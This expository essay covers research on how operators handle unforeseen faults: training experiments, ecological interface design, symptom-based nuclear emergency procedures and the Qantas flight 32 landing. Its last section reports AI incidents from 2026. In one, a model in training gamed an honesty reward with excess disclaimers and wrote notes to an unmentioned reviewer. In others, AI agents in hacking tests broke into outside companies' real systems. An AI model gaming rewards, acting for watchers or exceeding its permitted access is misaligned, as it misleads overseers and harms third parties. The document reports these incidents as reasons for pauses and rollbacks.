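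The groups differed most clearly in how long they took to identify a fault. Soon after training, the procedure group needed 92 seconds on average and the system group 109. Eight months later, the system group took about the same time (113 seconds), but the procedure group had slowed to 131. This matters for unforeseen faults because an operator may not meet one until years after training.

Both groups handled control panel failures about twice as well in the second test, despite eight months without practice. These failures were probably no longer new to participants, who had dealt with several of them during the original three-hour session.

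Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, reached a more favorable conclusion about teaching the system. Their paper appears to cover all three hours of the original session; the earlier paper analyzed only the first. People who had learned the system were better at keeping the cabin within limits, especially during less familiar and more complex faults. The procedure group did better on the lower-priority tasks, and an hour of noise in the middle of the session affected them less.

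In the 2000 paper, the lower-priority tasks included recording oxygen tank levels. During control panel failures, the system group missed 31.0% of these recordings and the procedure group 8.8%. This fits Rasmussen's account of reasoning as slow work that occupies most of a person's attention. A missed recording matters little in a simulation, but an operator working out one fault in a real plant may miss a reading that is the first sign of another.

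### Six rules on a card

Explaining how a system works takes hours of an instructor's time and requires trainees who can follow the explanation. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) tested a less demanding method. They taught CAMS to 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, with an average age of 18. The training took about four hours, and all the trainees learned the standard procedures for five faults. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 of them learned six general rules, three for diagnosis and three for control, including "Beware confusing one fault state with another!" and "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!" The other 20 spent those minutes learning how the European space program recruits astronauts.

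A week later, each trainee faced three practiced faults, three new ones and two complex ones, which resembled the control panel failures in the earlier experiment. The rules stayed in view on a card by the screen, on posters and in a projection on the wall.

| Measure | With the six rules | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong diagnoses, practiced faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
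| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The trainees with the rules made fewer wrong diagnoses, but their advantage was no greater on new faults than on practiced ones. The rules seem to have made them more careful in general. They also had more trouble keeping the cabin within limits during new and complex faults, and they felt more tired. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, since the diagnosis rules led trainees to stop and think while the control rules led them to act.

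The trainees with the rules did no better on a test of how CAMS worked, scoring 9.6 out of 21 while the others scored 10.4. So people can become better at diagnosis without understanding the system better, at least as a written test measures it. Morris and Rouse found that people could also know more about a system without diagnosing its faults any better. Neither result fits the simple view that training improves diagnosis by improving the mental model.

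The experiment somewhat favors the rules, because the comparison group could have spent the 25 minutes on more practice, which many of the trainees needed. Those without the rules misdiagnosed nearly half of the faults they had already practiced, so even these faults were not very familiar to them.

### Which knowledge of a device helps

People operate many devices without knowing how they work. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) give the example of the telephone system, which is very complex but which almost anyone can use. They proposed that knowledge of how a device works helps only if the user can work out from it what to do, and that this knowledge can be quite superficial as long as it is relevant.

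To test this, they built a panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. The goal was to make one light flash. One group of 20 learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Another group of 20 first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship from the television series *Star Trek*. This group studied a diagram in which power flowed from the ship through an energy booster to two accumulators, either of which could supply the weapon. They learned how the parts were connected, but not how an accumulator or a booster worked, and they had to pass a test on the diagram before learning the same ten procedures.

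The group with the diagram learned the procedures faster, remembered them better a week later and carried them out faster, typically by about 20%. They were also much better at finding shortcuts in procedures that were deliberately longer than necessary. For example, if the light for the energy booster stays dark, no power can reach either accumulator. Someone who knows the diagram can shut the panel down at once, but the official procedure was to select an accumulator and press the firing button first.

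Both groups had practiced all eight malfunctions, so this was not a test of new faults. Kieras and Bovair's second experiment comes closer. They taught no procedures and asked people to work out what to do while thinking aloud. Those who had learned the diagram reasoned from it and found the correct steps in almost the minimum time. The others eventually reached similar procedures by trying one control after another, but with far more effort.

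Trial and error was a reasonable strategy on this panel because a wrong button did no harm. An operator at a chemical plant may not be able to make many wrong guesses safely, so the gap between the groups could matter more there. But the panel had only a handful of parts, and the diagram covered every malfunction that could occur. No one had to diagnose a fault involving a connection missing from the diagram, like the solder bridge that caused problems for Davis's program.

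Kieras and Bovair's results also suggest leaving the science of how each part works out of operator training. It seems to have helped people much less than knowing how the parts were connected and that power had to flow along those connections. Shepherd likewise complains that courses in the process industries often consist of a diluted version of the physics and chemistry behind the plant's design. He attributes this partly to how easy such material is to prepare and to schedule in a classroom.

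*The training effects of principle knowledge on fault diagnosis performance* (Ham, Han and Yoon, 2007) compared knowledge of principles with knowledge of procedures, and drew on the same tradition of model-based reasoning in artificial intelligence as Davis's program. LG Electronics used the findings in an expert system that diagnoses faults in cathode-ray tubes, the picture tubes of older televisions. This is only indirect evidence about operators, because a program can trace every consequence of a model, while operators get tired and forget readings.

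### Why the results conflict

The training differed in whether people practiced using what they had learned. In the CAMS experiment, the system group spent several hours predicting and explaining real faults while an instructor corrected their mistakes. Morris and Rouse gave people written or spoken instructions about principles, and a test confirmed that they had learned them, but someone who has learned a principle may not think of it during a fault. Shepherd argues that people develop skill by applying knowledge to practical problems, and that companies are wrong to teach theory in one block and start practice later.

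This explains a good deal, but not why Morris's combined group diagnosed unfamiliar failures no better than the other groups, even though she taught them how the principles and procedures were related. Being told about the connection may not substitute for practicing it. Or the principles she taught, which described how plant variables changed over time, may not have helped much in finding which part had failed.

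The simulations also differed in how much understanding them could help. A person can learn to heat a beaker by watching the thermometer, and anyone who runs a network of tanks and valves for long enough may work out how it operates. Jelsma and Bijlstra warned that results from such simplified tasks might not apply to real plants, and built a more realistic simulation of a column that distills alcohol. One of its faults is a leak, which the automatic controllers can partly hide, as with the reservoir described earlier. An operator who knows to compare the flows in and out has an advantage over one who looks only at the alarms.

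Understanding can help even when the task is simple. Kieras and Bovair's panel was simpler than PLANT, and people who understood it still did better. An explanation seems to help when it lets people draw a useful conclusion that they would not have reached through ordinary practice. This is close to the test set out earlier for a functional model, and much of what trainers call theory would not meet it.

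Small samples are a serious problem throughout. If learning the system improved people's control of CAMS by one standard deviation, the average trainee would do better than about 84% of the procedure group. An experiment comparing seven people with ten would detect an effect that large slightly less than half the time, at the usual 5% threshold. The comparison of 19 Swiss trainees with 20 would detect it about 85% of the time, but would miss an effect half as large about two times in three. A finding of "no difference" from groups this small is therefore weak evidence that the training made no difference.

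Small samples also make positive results less reliable. The 2000 and 2007 papers on CAMS appear to draw on the same people, but only the later one found a clear benefit from learning how the system works. The earlier paper covered 17 of the 25 participants and one of the three hours, and its figures for control panel failures straight after training depend on a single incident per person. Treating the papers as separate experiments, one against Rasmussen's prediction and one for it, would count the same evidence twice.

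Finally, most of the new faults, including the ordinary ones in both CAMS experiments, were of the same general type as the practiced faults. The Hull participants, for example, had practiced on a leaking oxygen valve and later faced a blocked one, and a procedure for the first may well suggest what to do about the second. This would help rule-trained people keep up, and it may be the main reason the early experiments favored rules. There is little evidence on very unfamiliar faults. Patrick and Haines found that neither kind of training worked, while Hockey and colleagues found that knowing the system helped with complex faults. Even in those experiments, a correct answer existed, the researchers knew it, and the simulation behaved as its designers intended.

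On balance, the experiments support a modest version of Rasmussen's prediction. Knowing how a system works probably helps with a new fault if the fault resembles something the person understands and the person has practiced reasoning about it. The experiments provide little evidence either way about entirely new kinds of faults. Explaining the theory without such practice does little, and general rules of thumb can work as well or better when they incorporate the right theory. Unpredictably varied practice also helped Landman's pilots in an unexpected situation, although it was not a lesson in how the aircraft works.

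Hockey and colleagues concluded that training for safety-critical work should develop both kinds of skill, since each group in their experiment was better at part of the job. An operator who knows procedures can handle routine problems with enough attention left over to notice when a procedure stops working. But no training removes the limits of working memory. Even the people who understood CAMS had to find the relevant readings, remember how they were related and work out the consequences while the cabin got hotter.

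## Displays and diagnostic aids that show how a system functions

The other remedy is to show the functional model on the screen. If operators can see which flows must balance and whether they do, they don't have to hold those relations in mind.

Designers usually give each sensor in a control room its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to measuring with a ruler, which gives lengths, so someone who wants the area of a triangle also has to know the formula and do the calculation. Similarly, an operator with separate meters for inflow, outflow and level has to know the mass balance and calculate it. Moving the meters to a computer screen does not help if each number still appears on its own.

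### Ecological interface design

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed an alternative called **ecological interface design**, a method of designing displays that show a system's purposes and constraints as well as its components. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people and animals perceive what matters to them in their surroundings. The display should never force operators to work at a higher level of control than the task requires, but it should support all three levels. Vicente and Rasmussen give one principle for each level:

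- *Skill-based behavior.* Operators should act directly on objects on the screen, and small movements should combine into larger ones in the same way that small parts of the display combine into larger patterns. A practiced musician, for example, reads a group of notes as one unit and plays it as one movement. An operator of DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, sets a valve by dragging a marker along a scale instead of typing a command.
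- *Rule-based behavior.* Each cue on the display should correspond consistently to one of the system's constraints. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island did not, and Vicente and Rasmussen would have given the operators a cue that showed directly when the water in the cooling circuit had reached boiling conditions.
- *Knowledge-based behavior.* The display should represent the system at every level of the abstraction hierarchy, from its purposes down to its equipment, so that operators can reason from a model they can see.

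The principle for rule-based behavior is the most ambitious. A cue that reflects a law of nature keeps its meaning in situations nobody foresaw, so an operator could respond to it by rule and still do the right thing. Vicente and Rasmussen hoped this would combine the ease of following rules with the broad applicability of reasoning. It depends on designers choosing the right relation and having the instruments to measure it.

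### A balance drawn as a shape

In DURESS, the volume of water in a reservoir changes at a rate that depends on the difference between the two flows:

change in volume per second = (inflow − outflow) / density

Vicente and Rasmussen drew this equation as a figure. A horizontal bar at the top represents the inflow, another at the bottom represents the outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. When less water leaves than enters, the bottom bar is shorter and the figure narrows like a funnel, so the operator can see that water should be building up. The further the line leans, the faster the volume should change. A similar figure represents the energy in the reservoir, with the heater's contribution shaded darker than the incoming water's.

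A third figure between these two relates energy to temperature, which depends on how much water shares the energy:

temperature = energy / (volume × density × specific heat)

The operator reads across from the energy level to a diagonal line, then down to a temperature scale. Adding water makes the diagonal steeper, so the same energy corresponds to a lower temperature. For example, heating 1,000 kg of water from 0 °C to 40 °C takes about 168,000 kJ. The same energy would heat 2,000 kg from 0 °C to only 20 °C.

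Suppose the temperature of a reservoir drifts for no obvious reason. If the diagonal has moved, the amount of water has changed, so the operator looks at the mass balance. If the diagonal has not moved, the operator checks the energy balance to see whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, the shading shows whether the heater or the incoming water is the cause. The operator works down from the plant's purpose toward its equipment without calculating anything.

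Some faults are obvious on this display. If a valve is blocked, its marker is at "open" but the flow next to it is zero. A leak is harder to see. With the leaking tank described earlier, the line leans as it should for the two measured flows, so the figure looks normal, but the level rises at only a quarter of the expected speed. The operator has to notice this mismatch between the lean of the line and the movement of the level. The display makes the comparison easier, but it does not calculate the residual or raise an alarm.

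### Experiments with the two reservoirs

In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) compared two displays of DURESS. The physical display showed the equipment settings and the values the operator was supposed to maintain. The other display also showed the flows and the balances of mass and energy. The participants included both novices and experts in the physics of heat and fluids.

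Each participant watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds, then diagnosed its state and recalled the final readings. In some trials the plant worked normally, in some it had a single fault, and in others its behavior was random and did not obey the laws of physics. Participants had one session to get used to each display. They had no training in diagnosis, received no feedback, and did not know which faults to expect or how often. Vicente wanted to prevent them from learning rules, so that they would have to reason.

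People diagnosed the plant's state better with the display that included the balances, but mainly if they were experts. Those who diagnosed well also tended to have better memory for functional quantities, such as the flows of mass and energy. How well they remembered the physical settings had no significant relation to how well they diagnosed. People remembered much less from the random trials, although the display looked the same, so its visual form alone cannot explain why they remembered more when the plant behaved lawfully.

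The experiment cannot separate the effect of the shapes from the effect of the extra information, because people who used the physical display never saw the functional quantities and had to infer them. The link between memory and diagnosis is also ambiguous, since someone who has worked out the fault can reconstruct readings that they do not remember.

*Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) reports what appears to be the same comparison and a second experiment on how people use the fuller display. People who diagnosed faults well tended to start with the general state of the plant and work down to the details, as in the example of the drifting temperature. Earlier experience with DURESS predicted success more reliably than the other background factors the researchers considered.

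Both experiments suggest that a functional display cannot replace a functional model in the operator's head. The people who gained most already understood the physics, and knowing the particular plant helped too. A novice can see that a funnel leans but may not know what to conclude when the level does not change as the lean indicates. Vicente and Rasmussen expected that practice with a good display would teach operators a good deal about a plant, but that they would still need instruction, especially for faults they had never met.

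### Finding the discrepancy for the operator

A computer can also do part of the reasoning. In *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis* (1988), Wan Chul Yoon and John Hammer of the Georgia Institute of Technology describe an aid they built for diagnosing novel faults, which they defined as faults the operator had never met in real operation or in training. The aid contained a qualitative model of each component and of how the components affected one another. The model described the system's behavior in general terms instead of calculating exact values. Operators could enter a hypothesis about the fault, and the model would then reflect it.

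Yoon and Hammer (1988), in *Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis*, tested four kinds of help:

- *Normal behavior.* The aid predicted what the system would do if nothing were wrong.
- *Observed behavior.* The aid combined the operator's separate observations into a picture of what the system was actually doing.
- *Observed against normal.* The aid found the discrepancies between the actual behavior and normal behavior.
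- *Observed against hypothesis.* The aid found the discrepancies between the actual behavior and the behavior that a suspected fault would produce.

Yoon and Hammer reported that diagnostic performance improved by almost a factor of two when the aid combined the observations and when it compared them with normal behavior. They found no such gain from predictions of normal behavior alone or from comparisons with a hypothesis.

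The hypothesis aid failed even though testing a hypothesis is the most demanding way to diagnose a fault, and operators would seem to need the most help with it. The aid could test only the ideas that the operator already had, so it could not suggest the right fault to someone who had not thought of it. A prediction of normal behavior also leaves most of the work to the operator, who still has to establish what the system is doing and compare that with the prediction.

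The success of combining observations fits Rasmussen's accident review, in which operators mostly had trouble working out what state the plant was in. The comparison with normal behavior is a qualitative residual, and it also shows the operator where to look without requiring a theory of the fault.

The experiment tested one kind of system in a laboratory, and "novel" meant only that the fault was new to the operator. The aid also depended on its model of the components. Like Davis's troubleshooting program, it could be misled by a fault that created a connection missing from the model, although learning that the observed behavior was abnormal would still be useful.

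### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

The DURESS experiments used a small plant and short trials. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues ran a much more realistic test at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear safety research program in Norway, and reported it in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008). Six licensed crews worked on a full simulator of their own plant, a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor. In the closest earlier test, Greg Jamieson had also used a full simulator and professional operators, but for a petrochemical plant.

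Each crew consisted of a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one person in each crew. The turbine operators used three sets of displays:

- *Traditional* displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes, valves and pumps.
- *Advanced* displays kept these diagrams and added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings.
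- *Ecological* displays followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method, with figures for the balances of mass and energy.

The alarms and the way of operating controls were the same for all three sets of displays. After a day of training, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in three of the scenarios but not in the other three. Each crew used each set of displays in one scenario of each kind.

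Each scenario began with five to ten minutes of monitoring before the first alarm. The researchers then stopped the simulator briefly so that the operators could rate their workload. Dealing with the disturbance took another 30 to 40 minutes. Before the experiment, experts had listed what good operators should do in each scenario. During the runs, one expert watched the operators and awarded zero to three points for each item. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for workload to compare how well the displays supported problem solving.

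| Phase | A procedure fits | No procedure fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first alarm | Little difference between displays | Ecological displays clearly better |
| After the first alarm | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |

The effect of the display depended on both the type of scenario and the phase, which is called a three-way interaction. The probability that a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance was about 0.02 (F(2, 9) = 6.08), and the interaction accounted for about 12% of the variation in the scores. Averaged over all the scenarios and phases, scores did not differ significantly among the three sets of displays.

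Lau and colleagues attribute the benefit to how designers choose what to display. Conventional displays work for the events their designers anticipated, which is consistent with the small differences between displays in scenarios that had a procedure. Ecological displays give an operator a better chance of noticing an unanticipated event before an alarm sounds.

Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help crews deal with the disturbance afterwards, and they offered two reasons why this did not happen. Once operators have decided what to do, much of the remaining work is carrying out familiar actions, which is rule-based even in an unfamiliar event. Operators also used the same controls with every display, because the researchers had not designed new ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the experiment did not test either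 one.

This is the best evidence in this area that ecological displays help in unforeseen events, because professional operators used them in a realistic plant. It is still thin, since the improvement comes from six runs, one by each turbine operator, in a single phase of one type of scenario. Lau and colleagues had predicted a general advantage in the scenarios without a procedure, but the analysis did not confirm it (p = 0.19). The expert who scored the operators watched them work and so presumably knew which displays they were using.

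The adjustment for workload also complicates the result. Operators had reported lower workload with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional ones, and adjusting for something the displays affect can distort a comparison between them. The analysis therefore does not establish whether crews performed better overall with ecological displays.

The ecological displays were at a disadvantage because the traditional displays reproduced panels from the crews' own plant, while the operators had only about seven hours of training in the experiment. With more practice, they might have used the new displays better. The ecological displays also covered only part of the plant, so operators had to combine them with traditional displays for the rest. Lau and colleagues consider this mixture a limitation, but point out that real plants usually introduce new displays in the same way.

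### What happens when the sensors are poor

A functional display needs more data than a conventional one, because each balance requires a value for every quantity in it. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that sensors are noisy, that the designers' model of a plant is never exact, and that some quantities cannot be measured with existing instruments. The display will therefore show small discrepancies even when the plant is working normally, and Vicente and Rasmussen called for experiments on how well operators cope with them.

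In *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* (1996), Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson used the abstraction hierarchy to examine which sensors the plant would need and how a missing or unreliable sensor would affect what the operator could understand. Reising then tested these effects with people in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999). People who used an ecological display diagnosed failures best when they had a full set of instruments, but they lost much of their advantage over people who used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments when the instruments were barely adequate.

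Vicente and Rasmussen suggest a partial solution for quantities that cannot be measured, which is to calculate them where possible. But a calculated value can hide the fault that the display is meant to reveal. Suppose the leaking tank has no outflow meter, and the designer calculates the outflow by subtracting the rate at which the tank gains water from the inflow. The result will include the leaking water, so it will agree exactly with the change in level and hide the leak. The plant needs an independent measurement to detect it.

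Operators may also trust a clear and coherent display even when a sensor behind it has failed. The display can help them find the bad sensor, but only if it includes enough overlapping relations and shows the individual readings as well as the combined shapes, so that they can trace a strange shape back to a single instrument.

At Fukushima, even the valve lamps went dark when power was lost, so a better display would have been useful only with its own protected power supply and sensors.

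### What the designer leaves out

An ecological display shows the relations that its designers found when they analyzed the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen adapt a remark by the psychologist James Gibson about instruments and conclude, "You have to trust the designer." Designers cannot display a constraint they do not know about, so the method is limited by how well they understand the system.

An incomplete diagram can be worse than none. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on management decisions in which one group received a deliberately incomplete decision tree and another received no diagram. The first group did worse because they relied on the tree as if it covered the whole problem. An ecological display that omitted an important relation could have the same effect, and operators might be less likely to suspect the omission because the display looks complete.

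The reply is that every display omits something, but ecological displays omit less of what matters for unforeseen events because they show balances of mass and energy, which many faults upset in a plant that handles water and heat. This argument is weaker for systems without comparable laws, where designers have to find the constraints some other way.

### Slow adoption

More than fifteen years after Vicente and Rasmussen introduced the method, Lau and colleagues observed that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted it. They blamed a shortage of the realistic studies that would give plant owners the confidence to change a control room. The method is also demanding. Reising and Sanderson noted in 1996 that building a thorough abstraction hierarchy for a complex system was a large task and that few detailed examples had been published.

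Researchers have been more willing to use ecological interface design. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed its applications since 1992 and found that it had been used for a wide variety of systems in several fields, but that people applied the framework in different ways. Experiments on displays that share the name may therefore be testing different things. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that many projects had run into usability problems and misconceptions about the method.

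Plants also have a practical reason to hesitate over ecological displays. Operators spend most of their time on work that a procedure covers, and the displays brought little benefit there in the Halden experiment. Vicente and Rasmussen compared their method with one that derives displays from a model of the operator's tasks, and considered the task-based method better suited to predictable work. Lau and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of support, so that crews get help choosing and carrying out a response as well as noticing that something is wrong.

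## Keeping a system safe before the failure is understood

Training and displays help operators work out what has gone wrong. Operators can sometimes keep people safe before they know the cause, by watching the few functions that must not fail and restoring any that do. Nuclear plants adopted this approach after Three Mile Island. In 2026 two AI companies did something similar when they stopped training and testing models whose behavior they could not yet fully explain.

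### From events to functions

American nuclear plants used to write separate emergency procedures for different events, such as a broken cooling pipe or a broken steam line. A crew had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure. If they misidentified it, they took the wrong steps, and a combination of failures might match no procedure at all.

After Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to revise their emergency procedures. The industry turned to **symptom-based procedures**, which depend on the state of the plant's vital functions, not on the cause of the event. Reviewers checked the new guidelines against accidents with several failures at once. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines* did this by listing the symptoms and the operators' main actions at each stage of such an accident.

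Many American plants have pressurized-water reactors. Pumps circulate water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Westinghouse, which designed many of these reactors, ranks six critical safety functions:

1. *Subcriticality.* The nuclear chain reaction has stopped.
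2. *Core cooling.* Water is carrying heat away from the fuel.
3. *Heat sink.* The steam generators can take that heat.
4. *Integrity.* The reactor vessel is not at risk of cracking, for example from rapid cooling under pressure.
5. *Containment.* The building around the reactor is sealed and within its limits.
6. *Inventory.* The cooling circuit holds the right amount of water.

The order follows the barriers between the fuel and the public, starting with those nearest the core. For each function the crew have a status tree, a short series of questions about a few readings. Every path ends in one of four grades, which plants usually mark by color: satisfied (green), not satisfied (yellow), severe challenge (orange) or jeopardy (red).

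The core cooling tree is an example. Most of the thresholds below come from *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, unofficial study notes on the procedure at Salem, a New Jersey plant whose status trees use purple instead of orange. Thresholds at other plants differ somewhat.

1. The operator checks the temperature of the water or steam leaving the core. Above 1,200 °F (649 °C), the grade is red.
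2. Otherwise the operator checks the subcooling, which is the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point at the current pressure. If the gap is large enough, the grade is green.
3. If the gap is too small and a main coolant pump is running, the operator reads a gauge of the water level in the reactor vessel. At 44% or below the grade is purple, and above that it is yellow.
4. If no pump is running, the operator checks whether the temperature is above 700 °F (371 °C) and whether a second level reading is 39% or lower. If both are true the grade is red, if one is true it is purple, and if neither is true it is yellow.

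The threshold is 700 °F because water cannot be liquid above about 705 °F at any pressure. A hotter reading means that steam is leaving the core and that part of the fuel is probably uncovered.

Each grade other than green leads to its own procedure. The crew deal with a red grade on any function first, and if that function is core cooling, they get water to the fuel by any method that still works. A stuck valve, a cracked pipe and a leak nobody has imagined can all lead to the same branch of the tree. At Three Mile Island, the crew were relying on the pressurizer level, and the subcooling check would have shown them that the water was boiling.

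In Rasmussen's terms, the trees let a crew handle an unanticipated event with rule-based behavior, because the conditions in the rules are still meaningful when the event is new. Westinghouse also kept diagnosis in its procedures. If the crew recognize a particular accident, they follow the separate procedure for it while continuing to check the trees.

### What the approach depends on

Engineers could draw up a short list of vital functions because they know how a reactor can harm the public. To reach people outside, radioactive material has to get through the metal around the fuel, the cooling circuit and the containment building, so the engineers could ask what each barrier needs to stay intact.

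The crew also need readings they can trust. Salem's procedure, *Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, has separate subcooling tables for normal and adverse conditions in the containment, because heat and radiation make instruments less accurate. At Fukushima, where a faulty gauge showed water above the top of the fuel, a crew using a status tree could have given a safety function the wrong grade.

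Operators need a safe state to aim for, and shutting down a reactor is not enough to reach one. Two hours after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 1% of that, or 30 megawatts. This is enough to boil away almost 50 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure. Operators must keep replacing or recirculating the water, usually with equipment that needs power.

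Finally, the function has to fail slowly enough for people to check it and respond. When a response is needed within seconds, designers have to make it automatic, as they do with shutting down the chain reaction.

### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether crews using symptom-based procedures need to understand the event, or only to read each step correctly and carry it out.

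The researchers ran two kinds of emergency on the training simulators of two plants, with a different version of each emergency at each plant. Up to 11 crews faced each version during their regular retraining, which gave 38 cases. They videotaped the crews and looked for actions that no step in the procedures called for, such as searching for the source of a leak or questioning the next step. They took these as evidence that a crew was reasoning about the situation.

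| Emergency | What went wrong | What the procedures left to the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak between systems, version 1 | High-pressure reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe outside the containment | Finding and isolating the leak, with only a general instruction to try |
| Leak between systems, version 2 | The same leak broke a heat exchanger, so radioactive water entered another cooling system as well | Finding both leaks, since the steps did not always lead to the relevant procedure, which covered only one of them |
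| Loss of heat sink, version 1 | The steam generators lost their water supply for good, and a relief valve on the pressurizer leaked although it read closed | Noticing the leak and deciding whether to start the emergency water supply early |
| Loss of heat sink, version 2 | The same, but the crew restored the water supply | Noticing the leak and recognizing that some later steps would cut the water supply off again |

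The leaks between systems were hard to identify because they first looked like an ordinary broken pipe inside the containment. Some of the escaping water passed through a relief valve into a tank inside the containment, and the tank burst. Because of the resulting radiation, the procedures directed crews to the steps for a broken pipe. To find the real leak, the crews had to work out how water could have traveled from one system to another.

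Most crews did so, using pipe diagrams and alarm printouts as well as the procedures. They also had to keep working through the procedures while they searched, to reach the steps for cooling the plant. Some crews noticed that they were repeating the same steps and found another route.

The leaking relief valve posed a different problem. The crews were cooling the reactor as they tried to restore the heat sink. Water contracts as it cools, which lowers both the pressure and the level in the pressurizer. A leak through this valve, at the top of the pressurizer, also lowers the pressure but tends to raise the level, as it did at Three Mile Island. To detect the leak, the crews therefore had to notice a residual, meaning readings that the cooling could not fully explain. Most crews did, but two crews with a leaking valve at first attributed the readings to the cooling and decided against starting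 the emergency water supply.

In the version where the steam generators never got their water back, a caution in the procedure allowed crews to start the emergency supply if conditions "degraded." Starting it would have dealt with the leak but might have delayed recovery of the heat sink. Most crews did not realize they had this choice, and most let conditions worsen until a reading reached a limit for which they had explicit instructions. This is another example of people's reluctance to go beyond their rules.

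In every version, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty finding the problem and responding to it. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced the need for crews to diagnose and plan on their own. The crews still had to work out for themselves what was happening, if only to judge whether the procedure was working.

The researchers chose scenarios that the procedures did not fully cover, so the study shows that such gaps exist but not how often crews meet them. Each version had about ten crews, so 10% represents a single crew. All the crews had procedures, so the study does not measure how they would have done without any. But the gaps came from combinations of ordinary faults, such as a leaking valve during a loss of water supply, and real accidents would plausibly produce other gaps.

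### Qantas flight 32

On November 4, 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing away from Singapore. Fragments went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which puts the number of passengers at 440.

The A380's computers list failures on a screen in order of priority, with a checklist for each. On this flight the list included faults in the hydraulics, electrical supply, fuel system, brakes and flight controls. The crew kept the aircraft circling and spent about 50 minutes on the first round of checklists.

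Each checklist dealt with one system and did not account for the damage the systems shared. For example, the fuel load was becoming uneven, and the usual remedy is to pump fuel from one tank to another. The pilots decided against it because they did not know which tanks and pipes were still sound.

Richard de Crespigny, the captain, later wrote that he had stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and focused on what still worked. To land, the crew needed enough control, thrust and fuel to reach the runway, and a way to stop on it. They tested how the aircraft handled while they were still at a safe height. They also entered the failures into a program that calculates landing distance, which at first gave no result. The runway was dry, so they removed the settings for a wet one, and the program then calculated that they could stop with 100 meters to spare. They landed about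 an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst.

The aircraft was still in danger after landing. Fuel was leaking near hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down another engine because the damage had cut its controls. The crew kept the passengers on board at first, since the slides would have taken people close to both hazards. Firefighters needed about three hours to stop the engine.

In its final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew completed the required actions for many system failures, and it praised them for following standard procedures. These findings give less support to the account, sometimes told, that the pilots threw away the checklists and relied on their own judgment. The crew appear to have used the checklists while comparing each step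 with what the aircraft still needed, much as the better crews did in the nuclear simulators.

They also had more pilots than usual. Sullivan (2010), a blogger who summarized the preliminary report, says five were on the flight deck because one captain was training to check other pilots and another was supervising him. A smaller crew would have had less attention to spare.

The pilots landed without knowing why the disc had burst. The ATSB traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe inside the engine and published its final report more than two and a half years after the flight.

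### Pauses, restrictions and rollbacks at AI companies

When an AI model misbehaves in a new way, its developer can go back to an earlier saved version, restrict what the model can access or who can use it, or stop training it. The developer can do any of these before anyone has explained the behavior.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rolled back a model in training. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

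OpenAI restricted access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model had failed in ways that tests before deployment did not catch, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The larger pauses began after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could restart. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until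 August 28.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a test environment run by an outside partner was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

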